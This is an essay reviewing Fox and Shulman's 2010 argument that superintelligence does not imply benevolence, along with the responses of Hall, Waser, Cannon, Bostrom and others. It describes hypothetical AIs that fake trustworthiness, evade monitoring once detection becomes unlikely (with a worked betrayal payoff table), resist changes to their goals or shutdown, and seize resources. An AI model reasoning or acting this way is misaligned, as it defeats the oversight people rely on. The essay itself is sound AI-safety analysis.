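# Joshua Fox's argument that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, and its relation to the orthogonality thesis

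## Why did some people expect smarter machines to be kinder, and how did the Singularity Institute answer before 2010?

In the October 2010 conference paper "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence", Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman argued that greater intelligence does not by itself make an artificial intelligence (AI) good to people. Fox also gave the paper as a lecture. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a related and better-known claim, the orthogonality thesis. Both works belong to a dispute already under way in the 2000s, when several AI researchers expected machines to become more moral as they became more intelligent. The Singularity Institute, a small research organisation founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, came to think this would happen only if somebody designed the machines that way.

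A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Suppose somebody builds one with a single final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, of making as many paperclips as possible. It will soon have instrumental goals too, which it pursues because they help it make paperclips. It needs steel, electricity and money, and as long as other people own the steel, it needs their goodwill. So it may pay its bills and keep its promises for years. If benevolence means conduct that reliably serves human welfare, whatever the motive, then this machine is benevolent only if it would keep behaving well when it no longer needed people's goodwill.

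One reason to expect kindness from such a machine is value convergence, the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents will come to share the same, morally good, final goals. On this view, a machine built to make paperclips would eventually see that paperclips are not worth much and turn to something better. A more modest view is that an intelligent agent can keep almost any goal and will still find cooperation the best way to pursue it. The researchers of the 2000s mostly argued from cooperation, though they sometimes slid into value convergence. The difference matters because the argument from cooperation holds only as long as cooperating serves the agent's goal.

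### Hall and Waser on why intelligence should bring morality

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, argued at length for expecting smarter machines to be kinder in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Forty thousand years ago, he writes, people lived in tribes of a few hundred, more or less constantly at war. People today have essentially the same genes, but live mostly at peace in societies that span a continent. Hall credits this change to ideas, and argues that people got better mostly because they got smarter. He regards ethics as accumulated knowledge, much like a science, with a core of evolutionary theory, game theory, economics and cognitive science. He concludes that a machine that could read all of this, and understand it better than any human reader, would have a good chance of behaving better too.

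To support his thesis, Hall points out that criminality correlates negatively with IQ. He also cites World Bank estimates from 2006 that put wealth per head at $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. Intangibles such as education and the rule of law make up $353,339 of the larger figure, so honest dealing seems to go with wealth. But all of these data come from humans, who start with broadly similar desires and roughly equal strength, and who depend on one another from birth. A link between intelligence and decency in humans is weak evidence about a mind that shares none of these traits.

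Hall's other main argument, which does not depend on human data, is that an agent that looks far enough ahead will tend to stay honest. In *Ethics for Machines*, a talk on the same theme, Hall compared cheating to a mistake made by early chess programs. They looked only a few moves ahead, so a program might take a pawn with its queen without seeing that the opponent would take the queen on the next move. Programmers call this the horizon effect. A cheat similarly makes a small gain and suffers a larger loss later, when somebody finds out. Discovery becomes likelier as the number of intelligent minds nearby grows, and an AI with no natural lifespan cannot count on dying before it is caught.

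Hall also argues from trade. A skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while her neighbour Joe can make one of either. If she swaps twelve widgets for eight of Joe's doohickeys, she saves half an hour of work and Joe saves four hours. Hall concludes that even far more productive AIs would gain by trading with people. The arithmetic is right, but it only compares trading with Joe to leaving him alone, and omits the option of taking his workshop and running it at eight widgets an hour.

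Hall saw much of this difficulty. He expected corporate AIs to start out selfish and military ones to have motives at least as disturbing. He noted that two agents with different goals will each prefer to control any resource that both could use. He also granted that AIs might differ in ability far more than humans do, which could remove the pressure to return favours. But he forecast that about a decade would pass between the first AIs with general intelligence and AIs much more capable than people, and that no single group would control events in that time. The honesty argument depends heavily on that forecast, since it requires a society of near-equals who can catch and punish one another.

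Mark Waser, another AI researcher, made a bolder claim. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, Waser (2008) proposed a foundation for ethics that is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, a condition towards which a system moves from any nearby starting point, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. An AI that began under mild constraints would therefore move the rest of the way by itself. In a companion paper, *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Waser (2008) attributed human wrongdoing to shortcomings in foresight and intelligence. If these are the only causes, more foresight and intelligence should prevent it. Waser (2014) later explained the mechanism most plainly in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, arguing that any agent with adequate foresight will see that disregard for others works only briefly, until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks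 and torches".

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied within a week of the 2008 conference. In *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008), he accepted that ethics might be an attractor among agents of roughly equal ability, but noted that a system can have other attractors. Where abilities differ greatly, he expected another stable pattern, in which each group treats its own members ethically and the stronger group exploits the weaker. Human oppression is unstable because the oppressed are as able as their masters and eventually revolt. AIs may not be equally able, since they need not share an architecture or have similar computing power.

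Waser answered in the comments that slavery had ended for economic reasons, not through revolt, because ethical cooperation is more profitable in the long run. Goertzel replied that slaves never had drastically lower ability than their owners, so the example still concerns equals. Goertzel's argument is stronger. If free labour beats slave labour, that is because a person does more when free than when enslaved, which doesn't help people whose labour a machine does not need. Waser still held in 2014 that sociability would win eventually, since many diverse minds do better than a single immense one. But he conceded that a badly designed intelligence "could easily be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem", and he now wanted builders to give machines moral emotions that the machines could not edit.

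### What people expect of a more intelligent machine

Hall and Waser argued for their view, but many people seem to hold something like it without argument. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine pre-registered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, to test what people infer about an agent's morality when they learn only about its intelligence. In most of the studies, participants read about a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI or, for comparison, a man called Tom.

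The later studies bear most closely on the dispute, because they defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has. They also split morality in two. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgments. Moral motivation covered concern to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair. A paperclip maker could score high on the first and zero on the second. In the last study, 365 people in the UK read that a breakthrough had taken the agent from very low intelligence to superintelligence. They then marked how far each trait would change as a result, on a scale from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). The average expected changes, in standard deviations, were these:

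| Trait | AI | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral competence | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Moral motivation | +0.92 | +0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.78 | +0.22 |
| Danger | +0.46 | +0.20 |

The rise in perceived moral competence is reasonable, since a more capable system should be better at predicting what people will condemn, but the rise in perceived moral motivation is surprising, because participants had just read a definition of intelligence that doesn't specify which goals an agent has. In an earlier study, 362 people rated the agent before and after the breakthrough, and perceived moral motivation rose about twice as much for the AI (1.07 standard deviations) as for Tom (0.56).

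In the last study, however, people expected the smarter machine to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Across the other studies, greater intelligence raised perceived danger, lowered it or made no difference. Myers and Everett also note that among AI systems now in use, the more capable ones tend to match human moral judgments better, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. Some participants may have been generalising from chatbots they knew. If so, their inference would be roughly right for current products but a poor guide to a machine without such training.

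### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's most prolific writer on the subject, at first expected smarter machines to be kinder. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in the 1990s it seemed obvious to him that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality". He had worked out his own code of ethics by reasoning, and when somebody objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took this for denial.

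By 1997 he had an argument, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, set out in order to reject it. Let *p* be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let *V(a)* be the value of an act *a* if that is so. If nothing is better than anything else, every act has value zero. The expected value of an act is then

*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term is the same for every act, so it drops out of any comparison, and one may as well act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed for 2,500 years to find that meaning, so one should build a superintelligence that can. Anyone who objects that it would wipe out humanity must believe either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right, and if nothing is right, they have no grounds for objecting.

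The dilemma leaves out the possibility that there is a right thing to do and the superintelligence does something else, even though it might know what is right. Yudkowsky explains that he missed this because he thought of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind which derived a "should" would be bound by it. He had assumed, without noticing, that a logic able to move any mind would be the same thing as what humans mean by "right".

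*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dated June 2001, was the Institute's first long treatment of the problem. It presented benevolence as something for engineers to produce through the design of an AI's goal system. Yudkowsky defined "Friendly AI" as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because an AI that keeps improving itself will outgrow it. In one of his examples, a machine asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He observed that everyone who hears the story immediately recognizes this as unfriendly because of complicated judgment inside their own heads, and that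 the designer's job is to get that judgment into the machine.

By his own account, Yudkowsky had only half given up his 1997 belief when he wrote this. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that in 2001 he recommended Friendly AI as a precaution and didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence that turned everything into paperclips was possible. He gave up the rest of the belief some time after 2002, though he warns that his memory for the order of events is poor. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and a science-fiction story he was writing gave him a third example, a physical effect that forces a chosen outcome to happen. All three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. Once he thought of intelligence as the ability to steer the future, and of the goal as a separate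 part that sets the direction, he saw no reason why a powerful intelligence should have a good goal. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have filled the universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use, pursuing instrumental goals forever with no final goal behind them.

### Reading human motives into other minds

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, generalized this point. While the chapter was still a draft, Yudkowsky called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked readers to redirect their links from the 2001 document. The chapter begins with anthropomorphic bias. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because all human brains are built to nearly the same plan. They do the same with things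 built very differently, and it fails without warning. On this view, asking what "AIs" will want is already a mistake, because the word covers an enormous range of possible minds, and human minds occupy a tiny part of that range.

The diagnosis counts against the fear of robot rebellion as much as against the hope for kind machines, because resentment of masters is a primate trait, and so is the warmth that people expect from a wise elder. Yudkowsky advised readers to stop thinking up reasons why an optimization process in general would be friendly, and to ask instead how to pick out a particular one whose good effects they could justifiably assert. This is a strong reply to Hall's reading of history, but a weaker one to the horizon argument, which would apply to any far-sighted agent among powerful peers, however alien. Waser also doubted the premise about the range of minds, arguing that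 evolution keeps arriving at the same few solutions, so far fewer kinds of mind may be stable than are conceivable.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher outside the Institute, added an account of how an agent with an arbitrary goal would behave, which the diagnosis lacked. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their builders explicitly counteract them. The paperclip maker shows how three of them arise. It will try to acquire resources, because more resources mean more paperclips. It will protect itself, because it makes no paperclips if somebody switches it off. And it will resist having its goal changed to human welfare, because its future self would then make fewer paperclips.

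Hall had asked a similar question about which traits an AI would keep through repeated self-improvement. In his talk, he listed love of knowledge, self-interest, the ability to give trustworthy guarantees, and a long planning horizon. These traits would all be useful to the paperclip maker without giving it a reason to spare people who could neither help nor harm it.

The drive to protect one's goal is also a reason to doubt value convergence, because it suggests that a machine would not drift towards better goals as it grew wiser. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), including Shulman, illustrate this with Gandhi in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the Institute's position. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he would judge it by his current values. A machine with a bad goal would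 have the same reason to protect it as a machine with a good one, so much depends on which goal it starts with. This argument assumes that an agent's final goals don't change when its beliefs do, unless the agent chooses to change them. In 1997 Yudkowsky would have denied this, because he thought that a mind that found out what was right would have no choice in the matter.

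## What did Fox and Shulman argue in 2010?

Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, wrote the paper with Carl Shulman, who had also worked on the Institute's 2010 summary of its position. According to *AI Risk*, Fox's list of his work on the subject, the paper is on pages 456 to 461 of the proceedings of the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, held in October 2010.

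Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make an AI benevolent. The AI might behave well because it benefits from doing so. It might adopt a lasting disposition to behave well, because others trust agents that have one. Or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that people should not count on any of these unless somebody designs the AI to be benevolent. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon summarised Fox's lecture the same month in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon 2010). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Fox later discussed the same three possibilities, citing the 2010 paper, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox 2013).

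### Behaving well because it pays

In the lecture, according to Cannon, Fox traced one kind of benevolence to other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward. For example, a cashier who would happily steal still leaves the till alone if a camera is recording him, if he would lose his job for stealing, and if the job is worth having. Fox warned that people may be unable to monitor, punish or reward a superintelligence. Yampolskiy and Fox explain that an AI far more powerful than humans could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would not need anything humans could offer in return for good behaviour. Among humans, the state solves this problem by being stronger than any individual, but that does not help against a single intelligence stronger than the state.

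An invented example, which is not Fox and Shulman's, shows how the deterrent fails. Suppose a machine earns 10 by keeping an agreement with people and 100 by breaking it. If people detect the betrayal, they impose a penalty of 200, which leaves the machine with −100. If *q* is the chance of detection, the expected return on betrayal is

(1 − *q*) × 100 + *q* × (100 − 200) = 100 − 200*q*.

Keeping the agreement earns 10, so it does at least as well as betrayal only if *q* is 0.45 or more. The last column below gives the penalty at which the two do equally well for each chance of detection.

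| Chance of detection | Expected return on betrayal | Return on cooperation | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | −80 | 10 | 100 |
| 60% | −20 | 10 | 150 |
| 45% | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 20% | 60 | 10 | 450 |
| 5% | 90 | 10 | 1,800 |

The machine has the same goal in every row, and only its ability to hide improves. It behaves well when the chance of detection is 90%, so a long record of good behaviour under close watch is little evidence of what it will do at 5%. People could raise the penalty, but they would have to raise it ninefold between the third row and the last, just as the machine was becoming harder to punish. If the worst penalty they can impose is less than 90, even certain detection will not deter it. They could also offer it a larger reward for cooperating, but at 5% the reward would have to be 90, its entire expected gain from betraying them.

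Hall's argument for honesty has some force, because a machine that cheats often will probably get caught eventually. If each betrayal carries a 5% risk of detection, the chance of being caught at least once in twenty betrayals is about 64%. If a single discovery permanently ended all trust, petty cheating would be a poor policy. But a machine that can take everything it needs in one betrayal faces the 5% risk only once.

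Yampolskiy and Fox argue here against the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 2009 that people should care less about what robots want than about whether they obey the law. Hanson thought this would hold even after robots became vastly more capable than people. He reasoned that if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they would have a reason to keep it in force, and it would protect human property. Yampolskiy and Fox accept that law and trade may be enough while AIs are near the human level and perhaps have humanlike minds, but they reject extending this to superintelligence, and cite Fox and Shulman on that point.

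Hanson's proposal is better than a plain appeal to deterrence because people would not have to do the policing. It depends on the robots being unable or unwilling to apply one law to each other and another to humans. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) doubt this, arguing that powerful AIs could cooperate with one another while still exploiting humans, much as Goertzel had told Waser. They also point out that an AI could respect every property right and still ruin people by talking them into a series of bad trades.

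Fox's example in the lecture was how people treat animals, particularly horses. A horse cannot watch or punish its owner, and has only its work to offer. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite figures from the economic historian Gregory Clark to show what happened when this work lost its value. The number of working horses in Britain fell from a peak of 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924, after the internal combustion engine had replaced many of them. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for the horse's feed. So both sides can gain from trade and the weaker side can still starve. Humans would start in a better position than the horses did, because they own property and make the laws, but these advantages last only while somebody can enforce them.

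Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite psychological research in which people who feel powerful value those with less power less, ignore social norms more and feel less distress at others' suffering. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects machines to be kind because humans have become kinder. But like Hall's figures on crime and wealth, the research is limited as evidence about machines because it comes entirely from humans.

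### Dispositions that other people can check

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1986 that being trustworthy can benefit an agent even when keeping a particular promise does not. Suppose the paperclip maker wants to borrow a steel mill for a year. The owner refuses, knowing that a machine that always does whatever yields the most paperclips at the time would keep the mill. If the machine can show that it will return the mill whatever happens, the owner agrees, and the machine makes more paperclips than it otherwise could. So even an agent that cares only about paperclips has a reason to make itself trustworthy. Once it has really done so, it will keep its word even when nobody can punish it, so this kind of benevolence could outlast the kind that rests on deterrence.

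Yampolskiy and Fox grant that an AI might manage this better than a person can. It could show people its source code, and a clever enough AI might even find a way to formally prove its benevolence. They credit Hall with a hopeful version of the idea, in which weak early AIs have an incentive to adopt dispositions that people can verify, and people keep verifying them as the AIs improve. By the time the AIs could safely break their word, they would no longer be inclined to.

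But the owner of the steel mill can respond only to evidence of the machine's disposition. A machine that can fake this evidence can get the mill and keep it, which produces more paperclips than honesty would. Yampolskiy and Fox conclude that if an AI's ability to deceive outpaces its ability to give signals that humans can verify, the appearance of benevolence would do more harm than good.

The argument does not show that deception must succeed, and if people could reliably check every new version of an AI before giving it more power, Hall's plan might well work. But the AI would then be benevolent because people had rejected the versions that failed, not because intelligence had produced benevolence by itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an AI is under pressure to stay open to inspection only as long as it needs others more than they need it. Hall's plan also assumed a program that people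 could read. The leading AI systems are now large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and researchers can only partly infer a network's dispositions from those numbers.

### Valuing human welfare for its own sake

An AI that had human welfare as a final goal would need neither threats nor inspection. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether a superintelligence would necessarily have morality as a final goal. Yampolskiy and Fox answer no, and point to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The model does not specify what the reward is for. If paperclips bring reward, AIXI pursues paperclips as intelligently as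 it would pursue human health if that brought reward.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. But if intelligence means skill at achieving goals, the example still answers Chalmers's question, because the most intelligent agent possible in that sense can have any reward. It doesn't refute the view, usually based on moral realism, that a truly intelligent mind would also work out which goals are worth having.

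In the lecture, Fox also argued that an arbitrary goal would be dangerous. A simple goal could lead an AI to consume things that humans value. For complex goals, Cannon reports, he asked the audience to imagine all the ways the atoms of the universe could be arranged, and pointed out that humanity can survive in only a very narrow set of them. People need breathable air, a mild temperature, food and much else at the same time. If somebody picks a goal without thinking about people, there is no reason to expect the arrangement that best serves it to meet all these needs. Yampolskiy and Fox make the same point in terms of resources. People need matter and energy, almost any goal can use more of both, and a far more powerful AI would win the competition for them.

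Most arrangements of atoms are fatal to people, but engineers do not choose an AI's goal at random, and most will aim for something people can live with. The argument therefore does not give the probability of a bad outcome. It shows that the target is small, and that narrowly missing it may be no better than missing it widely. Yampolskiy and Fox give the example of an AI that maximises only happiness, which turns people into passive recipients of an electrical feed to the pleasure centres of their brains. Its designer chose something that humans value but left out everything else they value.

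Yampolskiy and Fox see no grounds for expecting a "Kantian shift", their term for a machine with a bad goal reasoning its way to a better one, because, as Omohundro argued, an agent will protect the goal it already has. They allow one exception, an agent with a higher-order final goal that favours changing its goals. An AI might, for example, revise its aims whenever it met a better moral argument, but only if someone had built it to do so.

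### Cannon's objections

Cannon agreed with Fox's conclusion that people should engineer benevolence into a superintelligence rather than wait for it to emerge. He was less convinced by the arguments and raised three objections.

Cannon responded to the example of the horses by citing the growing influence of the animal rights movement. Many people now protect animals that can do nothing for them because they value the animals' welfare for its own sake, not because the animals have become better at rewarding or punishing anyone. Fox's point about rewards and punishments therefore still stands. Cannon could answer that people came to care more about animals as they became better informed, and that a superintelligence would go further in the same direction. That answer would return to Hall's argument from human history, and to the question of whether better information would make a mind care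 about others if it had no human sympathies to begin with.

He objected that simple goals may defeat themselves. He asked whether an AI could succeed at winning chess games or wars, making money or curing cancer if, in pursuing the goal, it destroyed the context that made the pursuit possible. A goal such as making paperclips needs no human context. Some goals do need a context, but it's seldom one in which people do well. An AI that wants to win chess games needs an opponent, but a weak chess program will do. If making money means raising the number in an account, the AI needs a computer to hold the number. An AI told to minimise cases of cancer could succeed completely by killing everyone. The objection is strongest for goals such as treating patients, which require living people. Even then, the AI has a reason to keep a supply of patients, but no reason to keep them healthy for long.

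Cannon's third and best objection is to Fox's claim that a superintelligence would not learn to adjust its goal towards benevolence, because it would lack the contradictory goals that cause many humans to change over time. Cannon called this a weak position. He wrote that natural minds and even existing computer programs have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the context. He doubted that an inflexible intelligence would count as a superintelligence.

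Part of this confuses behaviour with final goals. A chess program that switches from attack to defence changes its behaviour, but its goal is still to win. Humans, however, seem to have conflicting final goals, and sometimes one gradually gives way to another. The argument that an agent will protect its goal assumes that it has a single consistent one. Fox's reasoning, as Cannon reports it, assumed that a superintelligence would have such a goal, but a messier design might not. Cannon is therefore right that goals could drift. He also needs a reason for them to drift towards human welfare, since a mind with conflicting goals of making paperclips and making staples may settle on either without considering people.

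Cannon did suggest a reason. He doubted that a superintelligence could persist if it was too inflexible to respond to the evolutionary pressures that, in his view, have made humans more benevolent. But these pressures come from living among others who can compete or refuse to cooperate, so they would hardly affect a machine more powerful than everyone else combined. And even if a malign superintelligence would destroy itself after a century, it could still kill people in its first year.

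### Fox's later work

Fox returned to the subject in October 2011 with a lecture, "Morality and Super-Optimizers", at the Van Leer Institute in Jerusalem. The title avoids the word "intelligence", which has human associations. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute soon made a similar choice, writing of "machine superoptimizers". Their chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 volume edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues that also includes "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model" by Yampolskiy and Fox.

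In their chapter, Yampolskiy and Fox define intelligence as optimization power, and rely on a measure by the AI researcher Shane Legg, who developed it with Hutter. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. The formula mentions no human trait, such as sympathy, self-awareness or a body, so an agent can score very highly without having any of them.

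The chapter then describes how different such agents could be. In a 1979 paper, Robert Freitas imagined an extraterrestrial with a small brain in each body segment and a separate awareness for each part. Goertzel had described minds that control many bodies at once, and "mindplexes", groups of minds joined far more closely than language can join people. Legg had proved that for any computable agent there are others whose behaviour it can never learn to predict. Yampolskiy and Fox infer that some possible minds are so unlike ours that no human could understand them.

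This adds a lot to the 2010 claim that a superintelligence need not resemble us, but it is little help in predicting which minds people will build. Yampolskiy and Fox grant that an AI may have some human properties because it originates in a human environment. This point matters more now than it did in 2012, because developers train the leading AI systems on vast amounts of human writing. Such a system can learn a lot about human values, though it may not share them.

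Yampolskiy and Fox drew the same distinction in their 2013 article when they discussed the Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes by predicting how humans would answer moral questions. They wrote that the test measures the ability to predict answers but not the motivation to act on them. Because humans do wrong even by their own standards, Yampolskiy and Fox also did not want a machine that copies human conduct. They thought it dangerous to give a machine its own survival as a final goal, and they did not want one that deliberates about right and wrong and reaches uncertain answers. They wanted machines that are stable and safe by design, preferably with a mathematical proof.

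## How does Bostrom's orthogonality thesis differ from the 2010 argument?

Fox and Shulman denied that intelligence is enough to make an AI benevolent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made a wider claim about which minds are possible. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point stands for a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal (at right angles), so an agent's position on one does not fix its position on the other.

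Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could have a lot of this skill and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate decimals of pi forever. Like Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, Bostrom warns against reading human motives into machines. He adds that an AI could be stranger than a space alien. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its young, but an AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

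Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. An agent may also need some processing power to have a goal at all, since the goal has to guide its decisions. And a mind that can rewrite itself, and urgently wants to be stupid, may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, Cannon (2014) noticed that Bostrom dropped the word when he restated the thesis in his 2014 book, and considered this an improvement. The exceptions give little reason to expect a superintelligence to be benevolent, since they don't rule out a highly intelligent agent that wants paperclips.

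### Hume, and pain on Tuesdays

An opponent might say that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that killing people is wrong, and that this belief would stop it from killing them. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot do this alone. On the Humean theory of motivation, an agent also needs a desire, so a machine that believed killing was wrong, but had no desire to avoid wrongdoing, would carry on as before. If the theory is true, it disposes of the objection. But philosophers dispute it, and Bostrom gives three reasons why his thesis could be true without it:

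1. Even if beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire could outweigh them. The paperclip maker might feel some pull from its moral beliefs and make paperclips anyway.
2. High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs. To predict people, a machine has to know that they think theft is wrong, but it doesn't have to think so itself.
3. Somebody might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

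The first reason won't persuade anyone who thinks a clear moral belief always overrides desire. The second seems the most persuasive, though it works only if a mind can be intelligent without moral knowledge. The third comes close to assuming the conclusion, because Bostrom adds the condition that builders could make such a system pursue any goal they chose. Together, the three reasons show that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, but not that it is true.

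Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Offered a mild headache on Wednesday or hours of agony on Tuesday, he takes the agony. When Tuesday comes, he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit argued that this man's preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because he needs only the weaker point that the man may still be intelligent. He could be excellent at forecasting, planning and arranging his affairs so that his pain falls on Tuesdays.

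Bostrom's narrow concept of intelligence makes the thesis easier to defend, but also limits what it claims. If full rationality includes seeing which goals are worth having, a fully rational agent might be unable to want only paperclips, but the thesis would still hold for agents that are merely intelligent. Bostrom chose the narrow concept because he wanted to know what powerful systems would do, and a machine can lack full rationality in this sense and still plan better than everyone who has it.

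### Which claim follows from the other

Bostrom's thesis supports Fox and Shulman's claim. If nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, there could be a superintelligence whose final goal is to exterminate humanity. That possibility is enough to refute the idea that intelligence guarantees benevolence.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals, so it cannot rule out that an AI whose final goal is making paperclips might treat people well because doing so helps it make them. Bostrom addresses that possibility with a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which develops Omohundro's point that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek survival and resources. Fox and Shulman had dealt with final goals and instrumental reasons in one argument. The orthogonality thesis addresses only the last of the three hopes they considered, that an AI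 would come to value human welfare for its own sake.

The 2010 claim could be true even if Bostrom's thesis were false. Suppose a superintelligence could have only two final goals, promoting human welfare or making paperclips. Fox and Shulman would still be right that it might not be benevolent, since it might have the paperclip goal. But this limit would contradict Bostrom's thesis, because it would exclude counting sand and almost every other goal. A critic who proves that some goals are impossible for a superintelligence therefore damages Bostrom's thesis, but to refute the 2010 claim, the critic would have to rule out every goal that leads to harmful conduct.

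The two warnings are much closer on instrumental motives. Bostrom grants that people might arrange things so that a machine's best way of calculating pi is to promote human welfare. But if the machine later expects to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". In his lecture, as Cannon reported it, Fox said the danger arises when people lose the power to monitor, punish and reward. In *Benevolence* (2012), an article on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, Fox and other editors likewise wrote that benevolence is useful to an AI only while humans are roughly its equals in power.

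Bostrom's condition is more general, since cooperating with people can stop being useful even when they are as strong as before. If the pi machine depended on human engineers for repairs, and then designed a robot that did them better, it would no longer have that reason to keep the engineers. But Bostrom concedes to those who hope for a balance of power that grabbing more resources may not be worthwhile among agents of similar strength, and that the strategic questions are not well understood.

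Bostrom also discusses agents that verifiably adopt promise-keeping as a final goal to win trust. Fox and Shulman treated such dispositions as a possible source of benevolence, while Bostrom treats them as an exception to the rule that agents protect their final goals. In his other exceptions, an agent might change a goal because other agents want it to, or because one of its final goals is to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. It might also drop part of a goal that takes a lot of resources to store and will hardly ever matter.

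### What the citations show

Despite this overlap, the citations don't show that Bostrom took his thesis from Fox and Shulman. The references in his 2012 paper include Yudkowsky, Omohundro and a different 2010 paper, which Shulman wrote alone, on Omohundro's drives and catastrophic risks. Bostrom cites that paper in the passage on verifiable promises, one of the places where he is closest to Fox and Shulman, but he does not cite their joint paper. The bibliography of his 2014 book also omits the joint paper, although it lists six other works that Shulman wrote alone or with others, including two with Bostrom.

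In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) list Fox and Shulman among nine works on the danger of an AI whose goals differ from ours. They cite Bostrom's new paper separately, for the point that a machine can be very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. The nine also include a 2003 paper by Bostrom, so he had been writing about this danger well before 2010.

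Bostrom thanks Muehlhauser for comments on his 2012 paper, and may have heard of Fox and Shulman's 2010 paper from him or from Shulman. But the acknowledgement does not show what Bostrom and Muehlhauser discussed, and Bostrom may have read the 2010 paper without citing it. The papers could also resemble each other without direct influence, because Yudkowsky had already separated intelligence from the choice of goal, and Omohundro had already described how agents with different goals would seek the same resources.

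### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a defence of the thesis, *General Purpose Intelligence*, in 2013. He starts by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wants above all to be much less efficient will not stay efficient for long, and it's hard to see how it could have become efficient. Other goals are too complicated to use. An agent that needed five planets' worth of material to write its goal down, or twenty years to check what the goal was, could not function as an intelligent being.

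Armstrong therefore defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. He also drops the claim that intelligence and goals can "vary freely" over time, and claims only that such agents are possible. His thesis would still be true if a superintelligence wanted paperclips today and something better after a year of thought. To show that it would keep its goal requires a further argument, such as Omohundro's argument that agents protect the goals they have.

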